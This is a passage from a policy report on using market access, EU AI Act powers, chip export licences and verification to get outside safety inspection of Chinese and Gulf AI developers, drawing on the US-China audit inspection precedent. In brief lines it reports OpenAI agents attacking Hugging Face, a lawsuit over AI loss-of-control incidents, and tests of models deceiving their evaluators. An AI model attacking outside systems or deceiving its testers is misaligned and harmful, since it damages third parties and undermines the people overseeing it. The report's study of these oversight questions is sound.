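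The most substantial Chinese document is a framework for identifying and managing frontier risks, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. They also released test results for Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered deception and help with weapons, and used software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step, but considers Chinese work on evaluation much less mature than British or American work. The framework gives Chinese companies a template in their own language, but they don't have to adopt it.

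The index grades depend heavily on what companies publish and on their answers to a survey, so a developer that tests thoroughly but says little will do badly. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes, METR and Apollo among its outside testers, but the testers' names were withheld in another answer, so nobody can check their independence. A good grade does not guarantee safety either, since OpenAI shared the top grade seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

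Even companies that publish frameworks don't always keep their promises. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a full safety report, and 60 British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul pledge. OpenAI's offer to its embedded evaluators falls short of what Altman promised in September. Neither company faced a legal penalty, but journalists and former employees could compare the promises with what the companies did, and OpenAI had to defend itself in public. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents that the state says showed a loss of control.

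Zhipu faced no comparable trouble at home for failing to publish a framework. Yet Zhipu and Tencent both took more care over the recent releases described in the last section, while the government was considering export controls. A foreign government that wants more such care would do better to ask what Chinese companies lose by releasing a dangerous model than to have them sign another voluntary commitment.

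## Making access to markets and investors depend on inspection

Chinese companies want foreign customers and investors, so a government that controls access to either can ask for inspections in return. China kept American inspectors away from its accounting firms' files for more than a decade, and let them in only after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. This is the closest precedent for sending foreign inspectors to a Chinese AI developer.

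### Laws that kept inspectors out

A company that sells shares to the American public must have an outside auditor check its accounts. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. In more than 50 countries and territories, its inspectors read auditors' working papers, which record what the auditors tested and found.

Several Chinese laws stood in their way. The Accountant, a trade publication, explains that companies must keep records of their Chinese business inside China, and that laws on state secrets and national security limit what foreigners can see. The securities regulator restricted access further in 2009. Since 2020 a revised Securities Law has stopped foreign regulators from collecting evidence in China on their own, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires official permission to give a foreign court or enforcement agency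 data stored in China. An accounting firm could therefore break Chinese law by opening its files as American law required.

An AI developer would face the same conflict, because the Data Security Law covers training records and test results as well as accounts. Chinese agencies have much easier access. National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) describes rules, in force since August 2026, that require companies to carry out a yearly security assessment of any "important data" they process. Regulators share the assessment reports with the police and state security. If officials classed a developer's training data as important, the security services would get a yearly report on it, while a foreign inspector would need permission to see any of it.

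Other countries also have secrecy laws, but most found ways to allow inspections. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) reports that the PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, but that Chinese officials insisted on reviewing working papers before the PCAOB saw them. *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) recounts that the two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, which stalled because the PCAOB thought its access was too limited.

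### The threat and the agreement

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required the PCAOB to decide each year whether a foreign government was preventing it from fully inspecting accounting firms. After three such findings in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, had to ban trading in the shares of companies that used those firms. PCAOB (2021) issued the first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. The firms it covered audited 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion in total.

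China began to give way the next spring. In April 2022 its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead any on-site inspection, and began helping the board obtain documents for three investigations. PCAOB's *China Agreement* (2022) lists the main terms that the two sides signed on 26 August:

- The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
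- Inspectors see complete working papers and can keep the information they need.
- They can interview, and take testimony from, everyone who worked on an audit.

Neither government published the full text of the agreement, reportedly at China's request, and they described it differently. In its statement, China mentioned "thorough communications" about inspection plans and said that Chinese officials would hand over the documents and take part in interviews. The American inspectors would have to work from Hong Kong. The Congressional Research Service warned that China could use these arrangements to influence which companies the inspectors examined and what they saw.

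The board then tested the agreement. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong (PCAOB 2022). They deliberately included the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies, and added an audit after one firm disclosed new information on the first day. Chinese officials met both deadlines for transferring documents and produced all the witnesses. In December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction.

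The PCAOB's own account is the main evidence that access was complete, and after years of failure the board had an interest in declaring success. But its inspectors' findings make a staged visit less likely. They reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. In all seven, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their conclusions. CFO Dive lists weaknesses in areas including revenue, goodwill and the auditors' independence. These findings do not prove that any company's accounts were false, and the board said deficiency rates like these were common in first inspections elsewhere.

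The public learned less than the inspectors did, because PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023) omits parts that American law keeps confidential. Firms also get a year to fix weaknesses in their quality control before the board can publish them.

China also reduced the number of audits open to inspection. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Inspectors could still examine some audits from the years when such companies were listed, but not later ones.

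### Access since 2022

The inspections have continued. The first two firms inspected handled audits for 40 per cent of the relevant market by value, and the PCAOB expected to reach 99 per cent by the end of 2023. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over its audits of the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies. That December the PCAOB published reports on another mainland firm and another in Hong Kong. Its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no finding of obstruction in effect at the end of the year.

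In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited China for four days and watched inspections in Shanghai. The visit came as Washington was increasing its scrutiny of the agreement, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Inspectors had to work from Hong Kong in 2022, so their presence in Shanghai suggests that access has widened.

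The Americans may have become less willing to act on what they find. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that in 2025 the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July, and only five afterwards. The figures show how quickly a change of leadership can weaken a foreign penalty, though they cover all countries and so don't show leniency towards China in particular.

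### Why the threat worked

The penalty *e* was large. The Congressional Research Service counted about 200 Chinese companies, worth $1.3 trillion in total, trading in the United States in 2022. Delisting them would have hurt American investors too, so Beijing might have expected officials to back down. But Congress had made delisting nearly automatic by giving the SEC little discretion once the board had made its findings. In December 2022 Congress made the threat more urgent by cutting the period from three years to two.

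Detection was also easy because the offence was refusing to admit inspectors. An inspector who can't get a file knows it at once, so *p* was close to 1. In the earlier weak-court example, the government gained by waiving the rule because detection was unlikely. If the same government gains 10 by refusing inspectors but is certain to face the foreign penalty of 10 and the domestic one of 2, its penalties total 12, so it does better to let them in.

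Once inspectors are inside, *p* again depends on what they can find. A government could admit them to a developer's main office while its armed forces kept the grid-breaking model somewhere else. The benefit of secrecy, *B*, would also be much larger for such a model than for most companies' accounts. Beijing could open the accounting files without giving up very much, especially after some of its most sensitive companies had decided to leave.

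The threat also worked because China could avoid the penalty by cooperating. A government weighs the extra loss from refusing, which shrinks if the companies may lose their listings anyway. Suppose delisting is a loss of 10, but the companies face a 60 per cent chance of it even if China cooperates. Refusing then adds only 4 to the expected loss. The domestic penalty of 2 brings the total to 6, and the government does better to refuse.

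American policy has been moving in this direction. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. The next month two members of Congress asked the SEC to consider restricting access to American investors for companies on the list, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026). Their reasons had nothing to do with whether the companies' auditors had cooperated.

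Courts can make the promise to spare a cooperative company more believable. The Pentagon put WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical contractor, on the same list in June. The company sued three days later and won a temporary order in August that required the Pentagon to remove it, although officials may list it again (Legal 500, *The Double Helix Bind*, 2026). The promises of England's kings also became more believable after 1688.

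A similar listing rule for AI would miss much of the industry. Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* confirms that its shares still trade in New York, so the rule could apply to Alibaba. But DeepSeek has no American listing, and Zhipu and MiniMax sold their shares in Hong Kong.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add smaller models because of their abilities or reach. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

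The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. China's chatbot standard does not require tests for the first three. A Chinese developer could therefore have to give EU regulators an assessment that the Chinese government had not required.

| Foreign model | Technical documents | EU representative | Risk tests and incident reports |
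|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no systemic risk | Required | Required | Not required |
| Open-weight under a free licence, no systemic risk | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Systemic risk, open or closed | Required | Required | Required |
| Not offered in the EU | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the source code, and order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

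These powers look much like those the American accounting inspectors won, but the Commission has no agreement with Beijing that would let it use them inside China. It can run a model in Brussels without such an agreement. But it would need the developer's help to read internal messages or find out whether the company has a more dangerous version, and the developer might need its government's permission to help.

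Open-weight release weakens the Act in two ways. It exempts a model from some duties unless the model counts as a systemic risk, and it makes a recall almost useless. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, shows how large the exemption can be. A common estimate of training computation is

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the European threshold. Yet R1, which took little extra computation, was good enough to alarm American developers. If a similar model were released under a free licence today, its developer would not need an EU representative or have to give the Commission technical documents unless the Commission designated the model as posing a systemic risk. The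 largest recent Chinese models may have used up to six times as much computation as V3, so some of them probably exceed the threshold above which systemic risk is presumed under the Act.

A developer can also stay out of Europe. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product for Europe takes on the developer's duties if the developer has clearly ruled out European use. The Commission can fine that company, but the rule does nothing about a hacker who downloads the weights.

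The list of code of practice signatories that the Commission announced in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral, but no Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign. Signing is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. It is harder to tell whether Chinese developers have appointed EU representatives or received requests for information, because the Act creates no public register of representatives and the Commission can request information without announcing it. Publishing the representatives' names would cost very little and would show other governments which developers the Commission can readily contact.

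### What bans on DeepSeek achieved

Several governments restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025, mostly over privacy and security concerns. In January Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with users' data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Australia, Taiwan and others banned the app from government devices.

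South Korea got more from the company. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February after the privacy regulator raised concerns. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April. One case is limited evidence, but South Korea had offered DeepSeek a way back into the market, as the American accounting law did for China.

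None of these restrictions made the underlying model less capable. Microsoft offered R1 on its cloud service within days of the model's release, and anyone in Italy could still download the weights. Banning DeepSeek from government devices keeps officials' data off the company's servers, which is a reasonable aim, but it gives nobody a right to inspect the developer.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

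*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposed a broader use of market access. An international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and check whether each country's laws, regulator and enforcement met them. It would certify countries rather than companies. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs needed to make AI.

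The penalty would grow as more countries joined. Suppose 30 per cent of a country's exports contain AI that the ban covers, and member countries buy half of those goods. The ban then threatens 15 per cent of the country's exports. If members bought 80 per cent of those goods, it would threaten 24 per cent. But customs officers would struggle to enforce the ban, because they couldn't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model had helped to design it.

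Aviation already works partly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits whether countries have adequate safety laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for fixing problems. The American aviation regulator makes its own assessments. If a country fails one, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones.

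American officials downgraded India's aviation safety rating in January 2014 and restored it 15 months later, after India had hired more inspectors. Thailand lost its rating in 2015 and didn't recover it until 2025. The threat of a downgrade evidently gives governments a reason to improve, but they can't quickly find the trained people they need. American regulators are also credible judges because they do so much of this work at home, where Stein and colleagues found that public bodies are heavily involved in designing aviation audits, gathering the evidence and judging it. No country has comparable experience of overseeing frontier AI.

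Aviation ratings measure technical competence far better than they measure limits on rulers. The United Arab Emirates has had one of the highest scores in the world without independent courts. Its government wants its airlines to be safe, and foreign investigators will usually hear about a crash. China could earn a similarly high AI rating for its laws, staff and tests while its leaders could still secretly waive the rules. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its army used a model capable of disabling a power grid.

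The Gulf may be more sensitive than China to a bad rating. In March 2022 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, put the Emirates on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls. The Emirates increased fines and prosecutions, and came off the list in February 2024. Listing brings no automatic sanctions, but Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that it reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average, which is a heavy loss for a financial centre.

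### Protectionism, retaliation and free models

A safety rule that excludes foreign developers also helps domestic ones, so Beijing has good reason to suspect protectionism. The PCAOB had a strong answer because it also inspected American firms, and most other countries had agreed to similar inspections. The European Union can give a similar answer, since the duties it imposes also apply to Mistral and OpenAI. The United States would have a harder time because the White House accord on outside evaluators is voluntary. If it demanded compulsory inspection in China, it would be asking more of Chinese developers than federal law requires of American ones.

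China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it answered new American trade restrictions with broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Within weeks, both governments had suspended their measures. National Law Review lists new Chinese regulations in 2026 against foreign "extraterritorial jurisdiction", so a Chinese developer that obeyed a demand from Brussels might face punishment at home. The prospect of retaliation makes a threat to deny access less believable, particularly if officials can quietly drop it. A deadline written into law helps, as it did with the accounting firms, but legislators can repeal it.

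The hardest developers to influence are those that earn little abroad. Suppose one has a worldwide turnover of €200 million, €4 million of it from Europe. Three per cent of its turnover is only €6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, nearly four years of its European sales. The company would probably leave Europe rather than let foreign inspectors read its files, and its published weights would remain available there. To get inspectors into such a company, foreign governments would have to control something it needs more than it needs European customers. For many Chinese developers, that is computing power.

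## Attaching conditions to chips and cloud computing

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and most of the best ones come from one American company. A government that controls their sale can license them on conditions, check whether buyers meet them, and refuse further deliveries to those that don't. The United States already does much of this in the Gulf, and since November 2026 it has extended its controls to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Its published conditions deal mainly with who uses the chips and cover little of what a model trained on them can do.

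### Why a chip supplier has power over a developer

An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, though a training run might use only 40 per cent of that. For a run of 10²⁶ calculations, one of the thresholds in China's proposed export controls, a developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million days of work by one chip. To finish in 90 days, it would need roughly 32,000 of them, with fast connections between them. Newer chips reduce the number, but ordinary computers are no substitute.

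Few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and buyers in the Gulf need the same American approval for chips from AMD and Qualcomm. American export law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so a buyer can't avoid the law by ordering from Taiwan.

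Suppose the United States licensed 30,000 chips to a developer on condition that independent evaluators test each new model before the armed forces receive it. Inspectors could count the chips, read the records of who had used them and ask the evaluators what they had seen. If the developer had secretly given the army the grid-breaking model, the United States could refuse the next delivery, but it could not easily take back the installed chips, which would keep working for years. A supplier that wants to keep its influence should therefore deliver in instalments, so that a buyer who breaks the conditions risks losing future deliveries.

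### Owner, customer and regulator in the Gulf

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. He also chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the state investment fund Mubadala, is the council's secretary general, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* reports that Mubadala is an investor in G42, along with Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake.

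The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to a research council of the Abu Dhabi government. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, has also chaired EDGE, the state's defence group. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and Humain, and as prime minister he heads the government that regulates them.

To stop G42 from releasing a model, an Emirati official would therefore have to overrule the country's security chief, who might also want to use the model. In the commitment condition, *c* is low because hardly anyone at home can punish a waiver, and *B* is high because the state gains as both owner and customer. Outside shareholders provide a small check. Microsoft has a seat on G42's board, so one of its executives can ask questions that a foreign regulator can't. But Microsoft also does business with G42,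 so it may prefer to avoid questions that could harm the relationship.

### What the United States has asked of G42 and Humain

Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an arm of the Emirati state, in April 2024, American officials worried that G42 would pass technology to China. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* reports that G42 got rid of its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, that year. The prospect of getting American technology led G42 to make these changes.

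Microsoft and G42 also signed an assurance agreement that the two governments had helped to develop. Microsoft told Reuters that the agreement required checks on customers and barred Chinese companies from using its technology to train models. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London and then pursue G42's assets in many countries. This avoids relying on weak Emirati courts, but Microsoft would have to be willing to bring a case against a company it partly owns, and someone harmed by a G42 model could not bring the case instead.

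Later approvals gave the American government a more direct role. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In February 2026 G42 announced plans to track its chips cryptographically and check who uses them. An American official quoted in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) said these measures could let policymakers see whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters.

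In July 2026 the United States dropped the licence requirement for some Emirati buyers. The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who may use the chips | Who checks | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agreement with G42, 2024 | Customers who pass checks; no Chinese companies training models | Mainly Microsoft | Damages through arbitration in London |
| Licences for G42 and Humain, 2025 | The two companies, on security terms | Commerce Department, partly from the companies' reports | Loss of the licence and legal penalties |
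| G42's tracking plan, February 2026 | Users whose identity G42 has verified | G42, with American officials able to watch | No fixed penalty, because the plan is voluntary |
| July 2026 rule | Emirati government, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies | Commerce Department, which keeps an export control officer in the Emirates | Loss of approved status and legal penalties |

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) includes the defence ministry and the armed forces among the approved government buyers. Washington therefore no longer requires a licence from the part of the state most likely to want the grid-breaking model. General bans on certain uses and users still apply, but US officials can no longer use these licence applications to ask questions and add conditions. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld (2026),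 in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment.

G42 and Core42 will lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or get it renewed. The rule does not define the phrase, and lawyers do not know whether it means registering in an American state, selling a majority of the shares or something in between. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) offers three explanations for the clause: Washington wants a way out if chips reach China, something to bargain with, or a stake in the company. American ownership would put G42 more firmly under the jurisdiction of American courts. It would also undermine G42's promise to other governments that their data would stay beyond the reach of American law.

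### Security conditions without safety conditions

A security condition keeps chips and models away from people who should not have them, while a safety condition requires a developer to check whether its models are dangerous or limits what it may do with those that are. The published American terms for the Gulf are almost entirely about security. Under the July rule, when an Emirati company applies to receive chips without a licence, officials consider American national security and foreign policy interests, including how well the company complies with export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced the rule in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The announcement cited military cooperation, the Emirates' promise to prevent diversion and Emirati investment in American data centres, but did not mention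 testing models.

Microsoft and G42 said that their 2024 agreement covered the responsible development of AI. They did not publish the agreement with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires tests for catastrophic risk. G42's safety framework came from its voluntary pledge at Seoul, and the July rule does not make G42's access to chips conditional on following that framework.

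Security conditions can still help with safety. An official who can see that one customer has reserved 30,000 chips for three months can infer that someone is probably training a large model. Strong security also makes the model harder to steal. But neither measure shows whether the model can hack into a power grid, or stops the Emirati government from using it to do so.

One reason Washington has not asked for more is that federal law doesn't require outside safety tests of American developers either. Another is that the Emirates has leverage of its own. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and supported the American war against Iran. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also points to private interests, saying that the royal behind G42 and the Emirati investment firm MGX secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial,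 a cryptocurrency company affiliated with President Trump's family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) adds that MGX used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. These dealings do not show that anyone traded chips for favours, and the administration has real military and commercial reasons for supplying the chips. But the Emirates has less reason to fear losing them if American leaders stand to lose by angering it.

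### American controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the revised rules stopped using the speed of connections between chips as a test and used performance density, or computing power relative to a chip's size, instead.

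Washington partly reversed course in January 2026, when it agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the newest, to approved Chinese customers. The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* lists the terms, which include a 25 per cent fee and a limit of half the volume sold to American customers. Buyers must have procedures to prevent military use. An independent laboratory must also test the chips in each shipment, but not the models that people train on them. Chinese developers badly wanted the chips, so the United States could have asked for safety tests of those models as well.

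The controls also had a large gap. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in other countries, because BIS had advised that supplying computing power as a service was not an export. The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describe its main parts:

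- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.
- A data centre that starts selling this much power to Chinese companies later also needs a licence, even for chips it already owns.
- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
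- Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

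At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations. But they could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, so the limit is low enough to matter. The limit applies to the total computing power of one data centre, or of several that work as a unit. A company might therefore stay below it by renting from unconnected data centres. This would make training awkward, but the company could still easily run a finished model.

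The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to give BIS explicit power over remote access, but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that BIS already has all the authority it claims. BIS also says its existing rules cover exports to a data centre whose main remote user is a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this retroactive, because companies had believed that renting was legal. If a court agrees with the critics, it could strike down part of the rule.

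Officials will consider each licence application separately, so they could in principle approve a rental on condition that the Chinese developer let outsiders test the model, though the rule doesn't require this condition.

### Chips that report their location

Smuggling would be easier to detect if a chip's location could be verified remotely. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow down the location further. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is without stealing the key.

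The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a location check on exported AI chips. Nvidia has since developed location software that customers can choose to install. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible hidden functions in its H20 chip and mentioned American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained such functions.

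Location checks would not have closed the rental gap, because they would correctly place a chip in Malaysia even while someone in Beijing was using it. They also would not reveal anything about the model being trained on the chip. They could help oversight by making an inspector's count of the chips more reliable, which would also matter for monitoring computing under a treaty.

### Smuggling, renting and Chinese chips

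The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Smuggling on this scale could supply several large training runs. Legal H200 sales could be far larger. Saif Khan, a former White House official, estimated that the January terms would allow about two million chips.

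Renting was probably more convenient for big companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, published in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies. These are one analyst's figures, but they fit trade data in which Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand are often among the largest importers of AI chips. Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

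China's own chips are improving, with Huawei in the lead, but its manufacturers have struggled to make enough of them. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese manufacturers can't buy ASML's best chipmaking machines and have had trouble getting enough fast memory. A developer can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but this uses more electricity and leads to more breakdowns. Beijing is helping domestic producers by discouraging purchases from Nvidia. In 2025 regulators pressed companies to avoid some of the chips that Washington was willing to let them buy, which suggests that China's leaders are prepared to slow their developers down to depend less on American chips.

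### Whether the controls buy safety

Supporters argue that the controls give Washington leverage. G42's break with Huawei is good evidence that access to chips can change a company's behaviour, but the evidence from China is weaker. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, according to The News International, so they clearly wanted the chips Washington was withholding. However, neither the H200 terms nor the November rule offers chips in exchange for safety work.

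The controls may reduce risk without any bargain, simply by slowing Chinese developers down, although a delay doesn't make their government any more answerable.

Opponents say that the controls make Chinese developers less safe, because scarce chips go to training and customers first. Several developers told Graylin that they had too little computing power for safety testing. This is hard to accept for basic tests, which are cheap. One task that DeepSeek V4 Pro always solved cost 28 cents per attempt. At that price, the 350 attempts in AISI's short hacking tests would cost about $98. Harder tasks cost more, but even at a hundred times that price the total would be under $10,000. Some safety research is much more expensive, such as training several versions of a model to see which one deceives its testers least, and a shortage of chips probably does hurt that work. But American companies with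 plenty of chips have also released models before finishing their safety reports, so a shortage can't be the main explanation for neglecting safety.

The effect on cooperation is harder to judge. The November rule came just before officials from the two countries were due to hold their first AI safety dialogue, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the talks. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion". The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS announced the rule, Xi and Trump pledged more cooperation on AI, according to China's account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's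 best option to contain chip row*. An economist quoted in that article thought the curbs had given Beijing a reason to stay close to Trump, in the hope of preventing more.

However, a friendly summit is easy to hold and does not show whether Chinese laboratories will accept outside scrutiny. Over a longer period, the controls probably do some harm. They intensify the rivalry that Zhang described, and they make foreign requests for safety information look like attempts to spy on an industry that the same foreigners are trying to hold back.

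American policy is also hard to predict. Within a year Washington approved H200 sales, exempted G42 from licence requirements and restricted rentals. Rush Doshi, a former White House official quoted by VOA, attributes the rental rule to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had opposed chip controls and resigned that month. If Doshi is right, no safety work by a Chinese developer could have prevented the rule, so Beijing has less reason to offer such work in return for chips.

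### How self-sufficiency weakens the threat

The commitment condition shows how quickly this leverage can disappear. Let *f* be the share of a country's AI computing that depends on chips the supplier can still withhold, and suppose that losing all of its computing would cost the government 30. The foreign penalty is then *e* = 30 × *f*, and the government gains by waiving its safety rule when

B > c + p × 30 × f

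The table keeps the earlier weak-court figures, with *B* at 10 and *c* at 2, and gives the total expected loss from a waiver.

| Share that depends on the supplier (*f*) | Loss if detection is unlikely (*p* = 0.3) | Loss if detection is likely (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 29 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 23.6 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 7.4 |

The threat works until the country can supply just over a tenth of its own computing if detection is unlikely, or about 70 per cent if detection is likely. Better inspection can therefore keep the threat effective for years longer, which is a good reason to ask for inspectors while the country still needs imported chips.

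A complete ban has the same effect on *f* as self-sufficiency, because the supplier has nothing left to withhold. It can then influence the country only by making a credible offer to resume sales. Bans also push the country to build its own industry. Selling chips keeps the buyer dependent for longer but makes its developers more capable in the meantime.

For the Emirates, *f* is close to 100 per cent and will probably stay there for years, since the country has no advanced chip industry. The United States could ask G42 for independent safety tests before it renews the company's status in April 2027. This request would be much more likely to succeed than a similar one in Beijing.

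## International agreements and how compliance could be verified

Governments that fear each other's AI can agree to shared limits. Such an agreement could make a dangerous model less valuable to both sides, whereas a threat to withhold chips only adds a penalty for building one. But each side would want proof that the other was complying, and most methods of verifying this for AI are still at the research stage. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to set up a channel for incidents, but not to any limit that inspectors could check.

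### How mutual restraint changes the reward for cheating

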